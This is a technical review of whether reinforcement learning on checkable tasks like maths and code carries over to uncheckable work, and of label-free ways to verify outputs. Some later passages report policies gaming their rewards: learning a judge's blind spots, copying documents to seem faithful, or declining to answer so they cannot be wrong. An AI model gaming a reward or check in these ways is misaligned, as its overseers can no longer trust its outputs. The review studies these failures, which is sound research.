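An open research problem has no human-written answer to compare with. A developer can instead write a rubric, use a formal proof checker or try to get a signal from the policy's own attempts. The other option is to train on questions that people have already answered and hope that the skill carries over to unanswered ones.

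## Does training on verifiable tasks carry over to the rest?

Many developers hope that reinforcement learning on maths and code will also improve work that no program can check. A model that learns to reason carefully about olympiad problems might then write better patient summaries, so a hospital would need fewer labels from its doctors.

This hope combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that the model gets better at doing uncheckable work, and the other is that it gets better at judging such work. If it only got better at doing the work, doctors would still have to decide which summaries are good. A model that judged better could take over some of those decisions during training.

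### Maths training and other tests

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used maths problems with known answers to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model (one not yet trained to act as an assistant). They trained one version by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They fine-tuned two others on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one on solutions written with its long "thinking" mode and the other on solutions written without it.

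Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 27.7% to 53.8%. On four tests of other reasoning, which covered science, programming, planning and medical exam questions, the average rose from 30.2% to 51.0%. (The paper prints 60.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%.) The researchers also used four tests that they class as "non-reasoning":

| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning on maths | After fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions |
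|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval, spotting invented content | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

To express transfer as one number, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain outside maths by the average relative gain in maths:

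transferability = (average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on maths tests) × 100%

For reinforcement learning and the non-reasoning tests, this comes to 29.3%. Most of that comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. The gains on the other three tests were 9%, 1% and 14%, and without CoQA the figure would be about 5%. The base model's CoQA score was so low that training may have mainly taught it to give answers in the expected form.

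The comparison with fine-tuning is more robust. Both fine-tuned versions got worse on all four non-reasoning tests, while the version trained by reinforcement learning didn't get worse on any. The researchers also surveyed more than 20 published reasoning models, and those trained by reinforcement learning again transferred better, although the models differed in many other ways. They attribute this to reinforcement learning changing the model less. It shifted the probabilities of fewer words, many of them logical connectives such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning also shifted the probabilities of many words irrelevant to the task. So some of the apparent generalisation is the model keeping abilities it already had.

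The study shows that maths training can help in other fields with answer keys. It doesn't show whether the training helps with work that has no answer key, because all twelve tests have answers that can be scored for accuracy.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did test open-ended conversation. They trained a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, on sets of 5,000 prompts, varying the prompts and the reward independently. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions in many subjects from Ma and colleagues' web collection, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared final answers with a reference, or from Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model trained on millions of preference pairs, which was given no reference answers.

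In the table, the last two columns show how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's reply to a fixed competitor's.

| Training prompts | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
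| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on maths with a verifier improved chat substantially, producing 45% of the AlpacaEval gain and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain that came from training directly on chat. But this transfer seems to level off. Ma and colleagues' own model of this size, trained against a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. When the researchers used chat prompts and the reward model instead, the chat scores kept rising with more prompts.

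Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger. A model trained only on chat requests, with a reward based on human preferences, did almost as well on MATH500 as one trained on maths. It was behind only on the hardest competition problems, the AIME, where it scored 11.7% against 14.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already recognise correct reasoning to some extent. The base model probably also had abilities that almost any sensible reward would bring out, since 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains on verifiable tests. These gains came from more than better formatting. After maths training, the share of MATH500 problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while the share with correct but badly formatted answers had never exceeded 1.8%.

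The starting point matters a great deal when interpreting the chat results. A base model that wins only 4.3% of comparisons has many easy improvements available, and Huan and colleagues' formula would put transfer from maths to chat here at over 1,000%. A hospital would start from a finished assistant that already has those improvements, so it should expect less from further maths training.

Language models also judged both chat benchmarks, and they may share the reward model's biases. On Arena-Hard, chat training still scored higher than maths training after a correction for length and formatting, at 77.0% against 62.8%. So training with the reward model probably did more than make replies longer and tidier, though the other changes may raise scores from model judges more than scores from people.

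The experiment is discouraging for a developer trying to avoid human labels, because the best conversational results came from the reward that depended on human preferences. Even on the same web questions, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval. On maths problems it added only 4.4, perhaps because two correct solutions are less likely to differ in ways a reader cares about.

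### Guesses about the leading models

Both studies used small open models and short training runs. Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model for about three hours per run on eight processors. The developers of leading models train for far longer, but outsiders usually don't know what they train on, so discussion of transfer in those models relies heavily on impressions.

In an editorial on AI in 2025, the researcher Gavin Leech wrote that after two years of trying, it was still unclear whether training on tasks with a verifier generalises to tasks without one. The exchange that followed is useful because the participants put numbers on their views, though the numbers are guesses rather than measurements.

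One objection was that anyone can see the improvement by talking to Claude Opus 4.5. It can explain a paper or propose follow-up experiments, surely better than a model trained only to predict text could. Leech agreed that he almost never used a model without reinforcement learning, but he guessed that the spillover to unverified tasks was below 10%, where 100% would mean that they improved in full proportion to the verified ones. He added that he didn't know which tasks the companies train on, which makes it hard to say what counts as spillover.

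The objection shows that current assistants are good at unverified work, but not that verifiable rewards made them good at it, since developers also use preference labels, rubrics and demonstrations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes separate reward systems for verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. Programs check logic, code and compliance with exact instructions, and learned verifiers check science and maths answers. For everything else, a reasoning model trained on preference pairs estimates how likely each response is to beat a fixed reference response. The open model's developers evidently didn't think training on verifiable tasks was enough. Comparing the finished model with its base version wouldn't show which reward had improved its writing.

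Another participant pointed to Claude's progress at Pokémon games. Leech suspected that any benchmark people talk about a lot gets optimised, but said an explicit denial would change his mind. Someone replied that, according to the stream showing Claude's games, Claude has never trained on them. If that is accurate, its progress is a decent example of transfer to a new task. But it doesn't show transfer to uncheckable work, because a program can easily tell whether a player has won a battle.

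Jacob Pfau separated the question of how strongly reinforcement learning generalises from whether there is a special barrier between easily verified and hard-to-verify tasks. He guessed that a developer relying on nearby verifiable tasks would need 3 to 10 times as many training samples as one training on the unverifiable task itself. His example was practising on more olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. He expected diminishing returns, so the multiplier would not be constant, and he accepted that some areas need training of their own.

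Pfau's guess is more optimistic than it may look beside Leech's. Suppose every tenfold increase beyond the first 100 samples adds 10 points. Then 100,000 samples of the task itself would add 30 points. With a tenfold penalty, 100,000 samples of the neighbouring task would be worth 10,000 of the task itself and would add 20 points. If improvement instead grew in direct proportion to the number of samples, the penalty would leave 10% of the gain.

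Yin and colleagues' results don't fit either guess neatly. Maths training gave far more than 10% of the available chat gain, which counts against Leech's figure, at least for a model that starts without any training as an assistant. Pfau's multiplier of 3 to 10 would predict that 46 times as many verifiable prompts would close the remaining gap, but they didn't. This doesn't refute Pfau, who had a more closely related pair of tasks in mind, but it does suggest that for some qualities of an answer, no amount of extra training on verifiable problems can replace direct training.

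Training on verifiable tasks plausibly carries over to the rest by teaching general working habits. A participant in the exchange suggested that verifiable rewards teach a model to write notes that don't later confuse it, and to work in a sensible order, such as reading the documentation before writing code and running the tests afterwards. Leech added backtracking from a failed approach. The shift in words like "But" and "So" that Huan and colleagues observed is consistent with this. The first participant expected the largest gains to be specific to the task, such as knowing where to place functions in a program. Leech complained that people had hoped for much more than good working habits.

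Such habits could help with a patient summary. A model that rereads the chart before finishing might find that it has copied the wrong potassium value. But rereading wouldn't show it which details from thirty pages the family doctor needs, and that is the part of the job for which developers wanted doctors' judgement.

The growing differences between laboratories' models are also weak evidence that transfer is limited. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, who told Kantrowitz that generalisation has limits, also said that the models were diverging more than they had been a year earlier, with some companies pursuing coding and others business software. If training transferred broadly, a laboratory's choice of training tasks should matter less. But companies may also specialise because their customers want different products.

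### Whether checkable answers train better judges

If training with verifiable rewards also made models good judges, that ability should appear first in fields close to the training tasks. In maths, however, DeepSeek's researchers found that models rewarded for correct final answers often accepted their own invalid proofs.

Training on verifiable tasks seems to carry over no better to judging writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, leading models from companies that rely heavily on reinforcement learning preferred machine-written sections to published ones. Their skill at maths and code had evidently not given them an expert's sense of what to leave out.

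Developers can also train a judge on verifiable results deliberately. *SWE-Critix* (2026) does this for coding agents, models that work through a programming task in many steps. The judge reads a record of the agent's work and decides whether the result is correct. It receives +1 if its verdict matches the result of the project's tests and −1 if it doesn't. An initial stage of fine-tuning uses written reasoning for a small part of the data, but 91.3% of the training examples need only a test result. Once trained, such a judge could assess a code change even if nobody has written tests for it.

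Any faults in the tests, like those OpenAI found in its audits, carry over to the labels. Every label also concerns code, so a high score on coding records would be little evidence of how the judge would assess a legal memo.

### Kimi K2's critic

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to carry judgement further in Kimi K2, an open model it released in July 2025. K2 acts as its own critic on tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Kimi, the company's product site, describes the idea as using verifiable rewards to improve the estimation of non-verifiable ones. The process has five steps:

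1. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on public and in-house preference data gives K2 an initial ability to judge.
2. K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt.
3. Acting as critic, K2 compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
4. K2 also attempts tasks with verifiable rewards, such as maths and coding problems. The results of these attempts update the critic.
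5. The updated critic ranks the next responses, and the process continues as the policy changes.

The rubrics come in three kinds. Core rubrics describe general values such as clarity, a natural conversational tone and objectivity. Prescriptive rubrics forbid particular tricks, such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's data team wrote the third kind for specific types of request. The critic can weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgment of quality, but some are mandatory.

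Human judgement therefore enters K2's critic through the preference data and the rubrics, and the verifiable tasks are supposed to keep the critic accurate after that. Unlike a fixed reward model, the critic continues training on the current policy's outputs for tasks where its judgements can be checked.

Moonshot's researchers don't specify how they use the results of maths problems to train a critic that compares essays. Presumably the critic sees a right solution and a wrong one, and training rewards it for preferring the right one. That could teach it to look for contradictions and unsupported steps, which would also help it catch an invented diagnosis in a patient summary. Such training seems much less likely to teach it that a summary should mention the follow-up test before the patient's diet.

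The published results concern the finished model. K2 won 85.0% of creative-writing comparisons in a benchmark judged by a language model, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 61.5% for GPT-4.1. It also ranked fifth on a public leaderboard, and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 user votes. Those users could not have shared the critic's errors in the way another language model might, so the votes are good evidence that people liked K2's answers.

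K2's writing results aren't evidence that the critic improved. Moonshot did not report the critic's accuracy before and after the updates, or compare K2 with a version whose critic stayed fixed. It also didn't measure how often the critic agreed with people on open-ended work as training went on. K2's writing could have come from its pre-training, its demonstrations or the rubrics, with the verifiable updates adding nothing. Moonshot could separate these explanations fairly simply by training two copies of K2, updating the critic in only one, and having people compare their answers at several points in training.

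The researchers acknowledge that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalise disclaimers and favour a single clear answer. Training on maths problems is unlikely to correct this, since they usually have one definite answer, whereas a doctor's summary sometimes has to record that the diagnosis is uncertain.

### OpenAI's olympiad model and the "universal verifier"

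OpenAI made the strongest claim of progress on hard-to-verify tasks in July 2025, when an experimental model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI researchers Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown discussed the model in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

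The team said it had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and deliberately avoided Lean, because informal reasoning applies to many more problems than formal proof does. Wei said the team was first excited by improvement on hard-to-verify tasks, whereas earlier work had concentrated on verifiable rewards. The model's reasoning also ran far longer than its predecessors', up to about 100 minutes, with several lines of work in parallel. Brown said the team probably couldn't give much detail about the exact techniques.

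OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists to check the final proofs. Three of them graded each proof, and all three agreed it was correct. This supports the claim about the proofs, but the question of general verification depends on what scored the model's attempts during training, which the team didn't say.

On the sixth problem, the model gave no answer instead of inventing a proof. Brown described something similar with a problem that a Stanford mathematician had been sending him for about a year. The new model still couldn't solve it, but unlike earlier models, it recognised that it couldn't. These cases suggest that the model has become better at judging its own work, but two anecdotes can't show how often it recognises a failed proof.

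Press reports then described an OpenAI technique called a "universal verifier", in which one language model checks and grades another's answers, using various sources to research them. The reports left the technical details unclear. The olympiad team didn't use the term in the interview, so the connection between the verifier and the gold medal is an inference by outside readers.

Some of those readers found the description underwhelming because it amounts to a language-model judge with extra resources. One speculative reading is that a judge with more computing time, information and tools approximates a perfect verifier, and training then pushes the policy towards whatever that judge accepts. Looking things up should help with factual claims, but it would help less with faults such as an overlong introduction. Another reader speculated that the method might resemble a form of debate in which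 one model estimates how likely each part of a proof is to be correct.

People also disagreed about whether olympiad proofs count as hard to verify. They are harder to verify than numerical answers, because a proof can run to several pages and take an expert hours to grade. But experts who grade them carefully nearly always agree, and in principle a proof could be translated into a formal language and checked by a program. A method might work on proofs because they have these properties, and then fail on a business plan, which experts can disagree about for years.

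OpenAI's claim that its techniques are general doesn't settle whether training on verifiable tasks carries over to other work, because a general technique can still need separate training in each field. The interview doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained the model extensively on proofs, in which case its gold medal would involve no transfer from checkable to uncheckable work. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level a few months later with a verifier built specifically for proofs, so reaching that level doesn't require a universal verifier.

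Hsu said the team hoped to apply the techniques to other kinds of reasoning, and Brown expected it to take time to build them into OpenAI's products. More than a year later, OpenAI still warned that those of its 722 manuscripts without a Lean version might contain errors. If the company had a universal verifier, it was not yet reliable enough to confirm that proofs were correct in mathematics, where OpenAI had most publicly demonstrated its progress.

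## Verifying with few or no human labels

Developers have also tried to get a training signal from models themselves, without paying people to judge outputs. Some methods check whether a model's answers agree, while others combine several unreliable verifiers or extract more information from one judge. All assume that models already tend to favour right answers over wrong ones, even if no single answer or verdict can be trusted.

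### Majority voting as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) replaces the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and took the most common final answer as the label. Attempts that matched it received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The researchers then updated the model with GRPO, using 32 of the attempts. The questions came from the benchmarks they later used to test the model, but training never used the official answers.

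Suppose the right answer to a question is 42, and five of eight attempts give 42 while three give 40. The majority answer is 42, so every attempt gets the reward an answer key would have given it. The right answers have an advantage of +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29, so the update makes the model more likely to answer 42, although nobody has told it the right answer.

Now suppose the model tends to forget a term in the calculation, so five attempts give 40 and three give 42. The vote picks 40, which reverses the advantages. Training then makes the right answer rarer, so 40 wins the next vote by a larger majority and keeps earning rewards. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and proposes checking answers with an external tool, which can overturn the vote.

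Zuo and colleagues nevertheless report large gains:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without its "thinking" mode | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

On MATH-500, training on majority-vote answers worked almost as well as training on the official answers to the same questions. On another set of competition problems, a small model's average attempt scored more than 20 points higher after training than its majority vote had at the start. The model therefore did more than learn to repeat its first votes, and the labels improved as its answers did.

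On AIME, the first votes were right on only 37% of questions, yet Zuo and colleagues calculate that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the winning answer and correctly received 0. The 92% is weak evidence of a good verifier, because if a model is right 13% of the time, a verifier that rejects everything gives the correct reward 87% of the time. Whenever the vote is wrong, only wrong answers are rewarded, so J in Rad and colleagues' theory is below zero for that question. The gains probably come from questions where the vote is right, with the habits learned there helping on the others. That would fit the results on MATH-500, where a small model gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

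Taking more votes helps only if the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, and gives the right one 55% of the time. A majority vote over nine attempts picks the wrong answer 38% of the time, and a vote over 65 attempts does so 21% of the time. If the model instead gives the wrong answer 55% of the time, going from nine attempts to 65 raises the chance of a wrong label from 62% to 79%. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the error due to having few votes from the error due to a biased majority, and conclude that the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Their method addresses the first kind of error by making updates more cautious where the vote is unreliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts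 a majority answer as a label only when the consensus is strong.

Voting also needs answers that can match. Eight summaries of the same patient are eight different texts, so there are no matching answers to count. A hospital could use voting to check single facts, such as the potassium value, but not to decide what the family doctor needs to know.

### When random rewards also work

Some of these gains might have appeared without any verifier. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, this raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, an exam newer than the model.

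A coin-toss reward favours an answer as often as it penalises it, so the improvement has to come from something else in the training. *Checking the Checkers* lists three explanations. First, clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model, may amplify what the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with maths. Second, the model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Third, strong models may benefit from almost any training of this kind. Proponents of this third explanation calculate that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal, and they find gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipped training under random rewards mainly to a change in how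 varied the model's outputs are. The dispute remains open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

TTRL's most impressive result, a rise of 36.7 points, comes from the same model and benchmark as the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. The set-ups differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much the votes contributed. Measuring that would require a random-reward run in TTRL's set-up. Llama's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is better evidence for voting, since random rewards did little for that family. The same caution applies to any method in this area tested only on Qwen models and old maths benchmarks.

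### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement between labels on different questions, instead of between answers to one question. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a pretrained model label a whole collection of examples as true or false. The examples can be statements such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", so ICM could in principle label pairs of patient summaries. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

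U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researchers take the probability the model assigns to each label given all the others, and add up the logarithms. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements about which of two behaviours is more harmless: honesty over lying (1), lying over honesty (2), writing correct code over hacking the tests (3), and hacking the tests over writing correct code (4). The probabilities below are invented.

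| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logarithms | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 |
| All four | 0.9 | −0.42 | 2 |

Labelling 1 and 4 true scores badly because no single idea of harmlessness explains both. Labelling 2 and 4 true is consistent, but it doesn't fit what the model learned about the word "harmless" from ordinary text. Labelling everything true is easy to predict but meaningless, so the score penalises contradictions.

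There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model considers most probable in view of the rest.
3. It repairs any contradiction this causes by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks over time.
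5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Step 4 lets the search escape early mistakes. With the researchers' settings, the search initially has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5, and this chance falls to about 2% after a thousand steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

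The table shows the accuracy of Llama models that learned from different labels.

| Task | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to primary-school maths problems | 78.1% (reference) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (reference) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
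| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 80.5% (reference) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On helpful replies, ICM's labels were better than one annotator's at teaching a model what people in general prefer. This is a narrower result than beating human judgement, because the human training labels came from one person per example, while the test used the majority view of four people. The blogger task is more striking because people got only 60% of the test pairs right, so their labels could not have taught the model to reach 80%. The researchers chose the task to study what a pretrained model already contains, not because it was useful in itself.

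Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with a version of ICM, trained a reward model on them, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They compared it with an assistant trained in the same way on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two were about equal on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, so nobody tested directly whether people liked them equally.

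With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 careful human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on labels from ICM. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult test sets, where it reached 66% while most of the others did little better than chance. ICM beat human supervision by about 6% on average when people had supplied only 512 labels, which makes it useful for a developer with a small budget.

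The researchers built one task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. They conclude that the method can bring out only concepts already "salient" to the pretrained model. They also say people must still write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

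### Weaver: combining weak verifiers

A developer who has several unreliable verifiers can also compare them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, which combines up to 33 open reward models and judge models. A simple average works poorly because some verifiers are much better than others, and weighting them normally requires many labelled answers. Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

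A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half of all answers are right, and three verifiers make their mistakes independently. Let a, b and c be the share of answers each judges correctly. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so 2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If the first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first's accuracy, a, is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third, without anyone labelling an answer.

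These accuracies determine how much each verdict counts. When a 90% accurate verifier accepts an answer, it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 9. An 80% one multiplies them by 4 and a 70% one by 2.3. If the best verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds are 9 to 9.3, or almost even, whereas a majority vote would reject the answer.

Weaver has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance, because the same agreement rates would occur if they were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. It discards poor verifiers first. It also assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently. If several are biased toward long answers, their agreement looks like accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

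Weaver still uses some labels, to estimate what share of answers is right and to set the score at which each verifier counts as accepting an answer. The researchers describe a labelled set of about 1% of the questions, or five to ten. In one comparison, average accuracy was 79.0% with a default threshold, 84.5% with 1% of the questions labelled and 87.5% with 5%. Labelling 1% of the questions therefore raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Weaver's headline average of 87.7% is closer to the result with 5% labelled than to the result with 1%.

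That average comes from having Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and letting Weaver choose one:

| Test | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

This is a large improvement on voting, and it brought an older model to about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. However, all four tests have answer keys, and Weaver had trouble finding the right answers to harder competition problems when very few of the candidates were correct. Weaver needs few new labels, but it also reuses labels that other developers have already bought, because human preferences helped train many reward models of this kind.

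### LLM-as-a-Verifier: averaging one judge's scores

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (July 2026) get more information from a single judge model by averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each score before it prints one. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and answer B a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 3. An ordinary judge would tie them by printing 5 for both, but the averages are 4.6 and 4.1, so A ranks higher.

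The full method averages in three ways:

score = average over criteria and repeats of Σ (probability of each score × its value)

The researchers used a 20-point scale, eight repeats and, for coding, three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output is right and whether the logs show errors. On command-line tasks, the judge picked the better of two attempts 73.1% of the time with the coarsest scale and 77.5% with the finest. Going from one repeat to sixteen raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Combining the criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 76.4% for the best single criterion. Repeats remove random variation in the judge's scores but not any consistent bias.

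Breaking ties can introduce errors. In one example, which the researchers ran 100 times, the ordinary judge picked the right attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never picked the wrong one. The finer method picked the right attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. That is more accurate than using the ordinary judge and tossing a coin for its ties, which would pick the right attempt about 56 times, but a developer who could send ties to a person might prefer the ordinary judge.

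The researchers applied the method to four fields without training a new judge for any of them.

| Field and test | Average attempt or ordinary judge | LLM-as-a-Verifier | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench V2) | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| Tasks in simulated patient records (MedAgentBench) | 70.2% | 73.3% | not given |
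| Comparing robot videos (RoboRewardBench) | 70.8% | 87.4% | 100% |

For the first three tests, the judge chose among three or five attempts at each task. It achieved 38% of the possible improvement in command-line work and 25% in bug fixing. On bug fixing, it beat the best of the three models that wrote the attempts by only 1.4 points, or seven of the benchmark's 500 tasks, at least 82 of which are faulty. The robotics result is stronger, because the judge also beat a reward model trained on about 45,000 robot episodes (81.4%). The method worked on code, patient records and video, which is evidence that it applies broadly. But people wrote the criteria, and the gains in the medical test came from tasks with checkable results.

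Choosing among a few finished outputs is also a mild test of a verifier. Picking the best of five moves the outputs a KL divergence of only 0.8 from the policy by Gao and colleagues' formula, and picking the best of 100, as Weaver does, moves them 3.6. Training can move them much further. Saad-Falcon and colleagues only chose among outputs. Kwok and colleagues trained on their verifier's scores, but added them to the true reward instead of replacing it. On maths, Qwen3-8B then needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. A simulated robot learned 1.8 times faster and succeeded 76% of the time instead of 69%. These experiments show that the score is a useful supplement to the true reward, but they didn't test training without that reward.

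### Training on a judge without reference answers

Other experiments suggest that judging without reference answers is risky. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, 20.4% of which were right. Without reference answers, Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0%. Both judges overestimated the answers' accuracy by more than a factor of two.

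A policy trained on such verdicts can learn the judge's mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured this on PopQA, a collection of factual questions. On about 19 of every 100 training questions, a Qwen policy replaced its original answer with a wrong one that a Qwen judge, at its default threshold, had rewarded. The strictest threshold cut this to fewer than one in 100, but the policy then withheld many right answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is structural when a model trains against its own judgements without references.

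Such judges can be used on retrieval systems, which look up documents and answer from them, because a judge can check whether an answer is faithful to the documents without knowing whether it is right. In a November 2026 study, researchers trained retrieval systems on easily computed proxies for judges' criteria, and accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, fell from 0.51 to 0.21. A judge without reference answers would still have rated the outputs as highly faithful, because the systems had copied them from the documents. A patient summary copied sentence by sentence from the notes would pass the same check, even if it left out the blood test.

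Penalizing a model for one trick can lead it to use another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports similar training with Qwen and Llama models. On the two test collections where the untrained models erred most, Qwen models trained with ordinary GRPO declined to answer 44% to 76% of the questions, since an answer that makes no claims can't be unfaithful. The Llama models copied more than before. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, one Qwen model declined 94% to 95% of the questions in those collections, and the Llama models wrote shorter answers.

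Testing a checker in advance may not show whether it is suitable for training. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four claim checkers as rewards for a medical retrieval system. A checker's usefulness as a training signal depended on how its verdicts were distributed during training, not on its accuracy on held-out examples. Even an accurate checker gives GRPO no signal if all the answers in a group receive the same verdict.

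### Can these methods add knowledge?

A common objection is that methods like these only bring out what a model has already learned. Much of the evidence supports this. ICM failed on the sun poems, TTRL helped less on harder problems, and random rewards worked for a model that already had useful habits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on sequences of random words. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the words. Neither the reward nor the "problem" contained any information, so the instruction must have drawn out abilities the model already had.

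The objection also applies to training with labels. Wen and colleagues cite a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, can solve at least as many problems as models trained with verifiable rewards. This suggests that training with even a perfect answer key mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. But success in many attempts can overstate what a model knows. On a multiple-choice question with four options, sixteen random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

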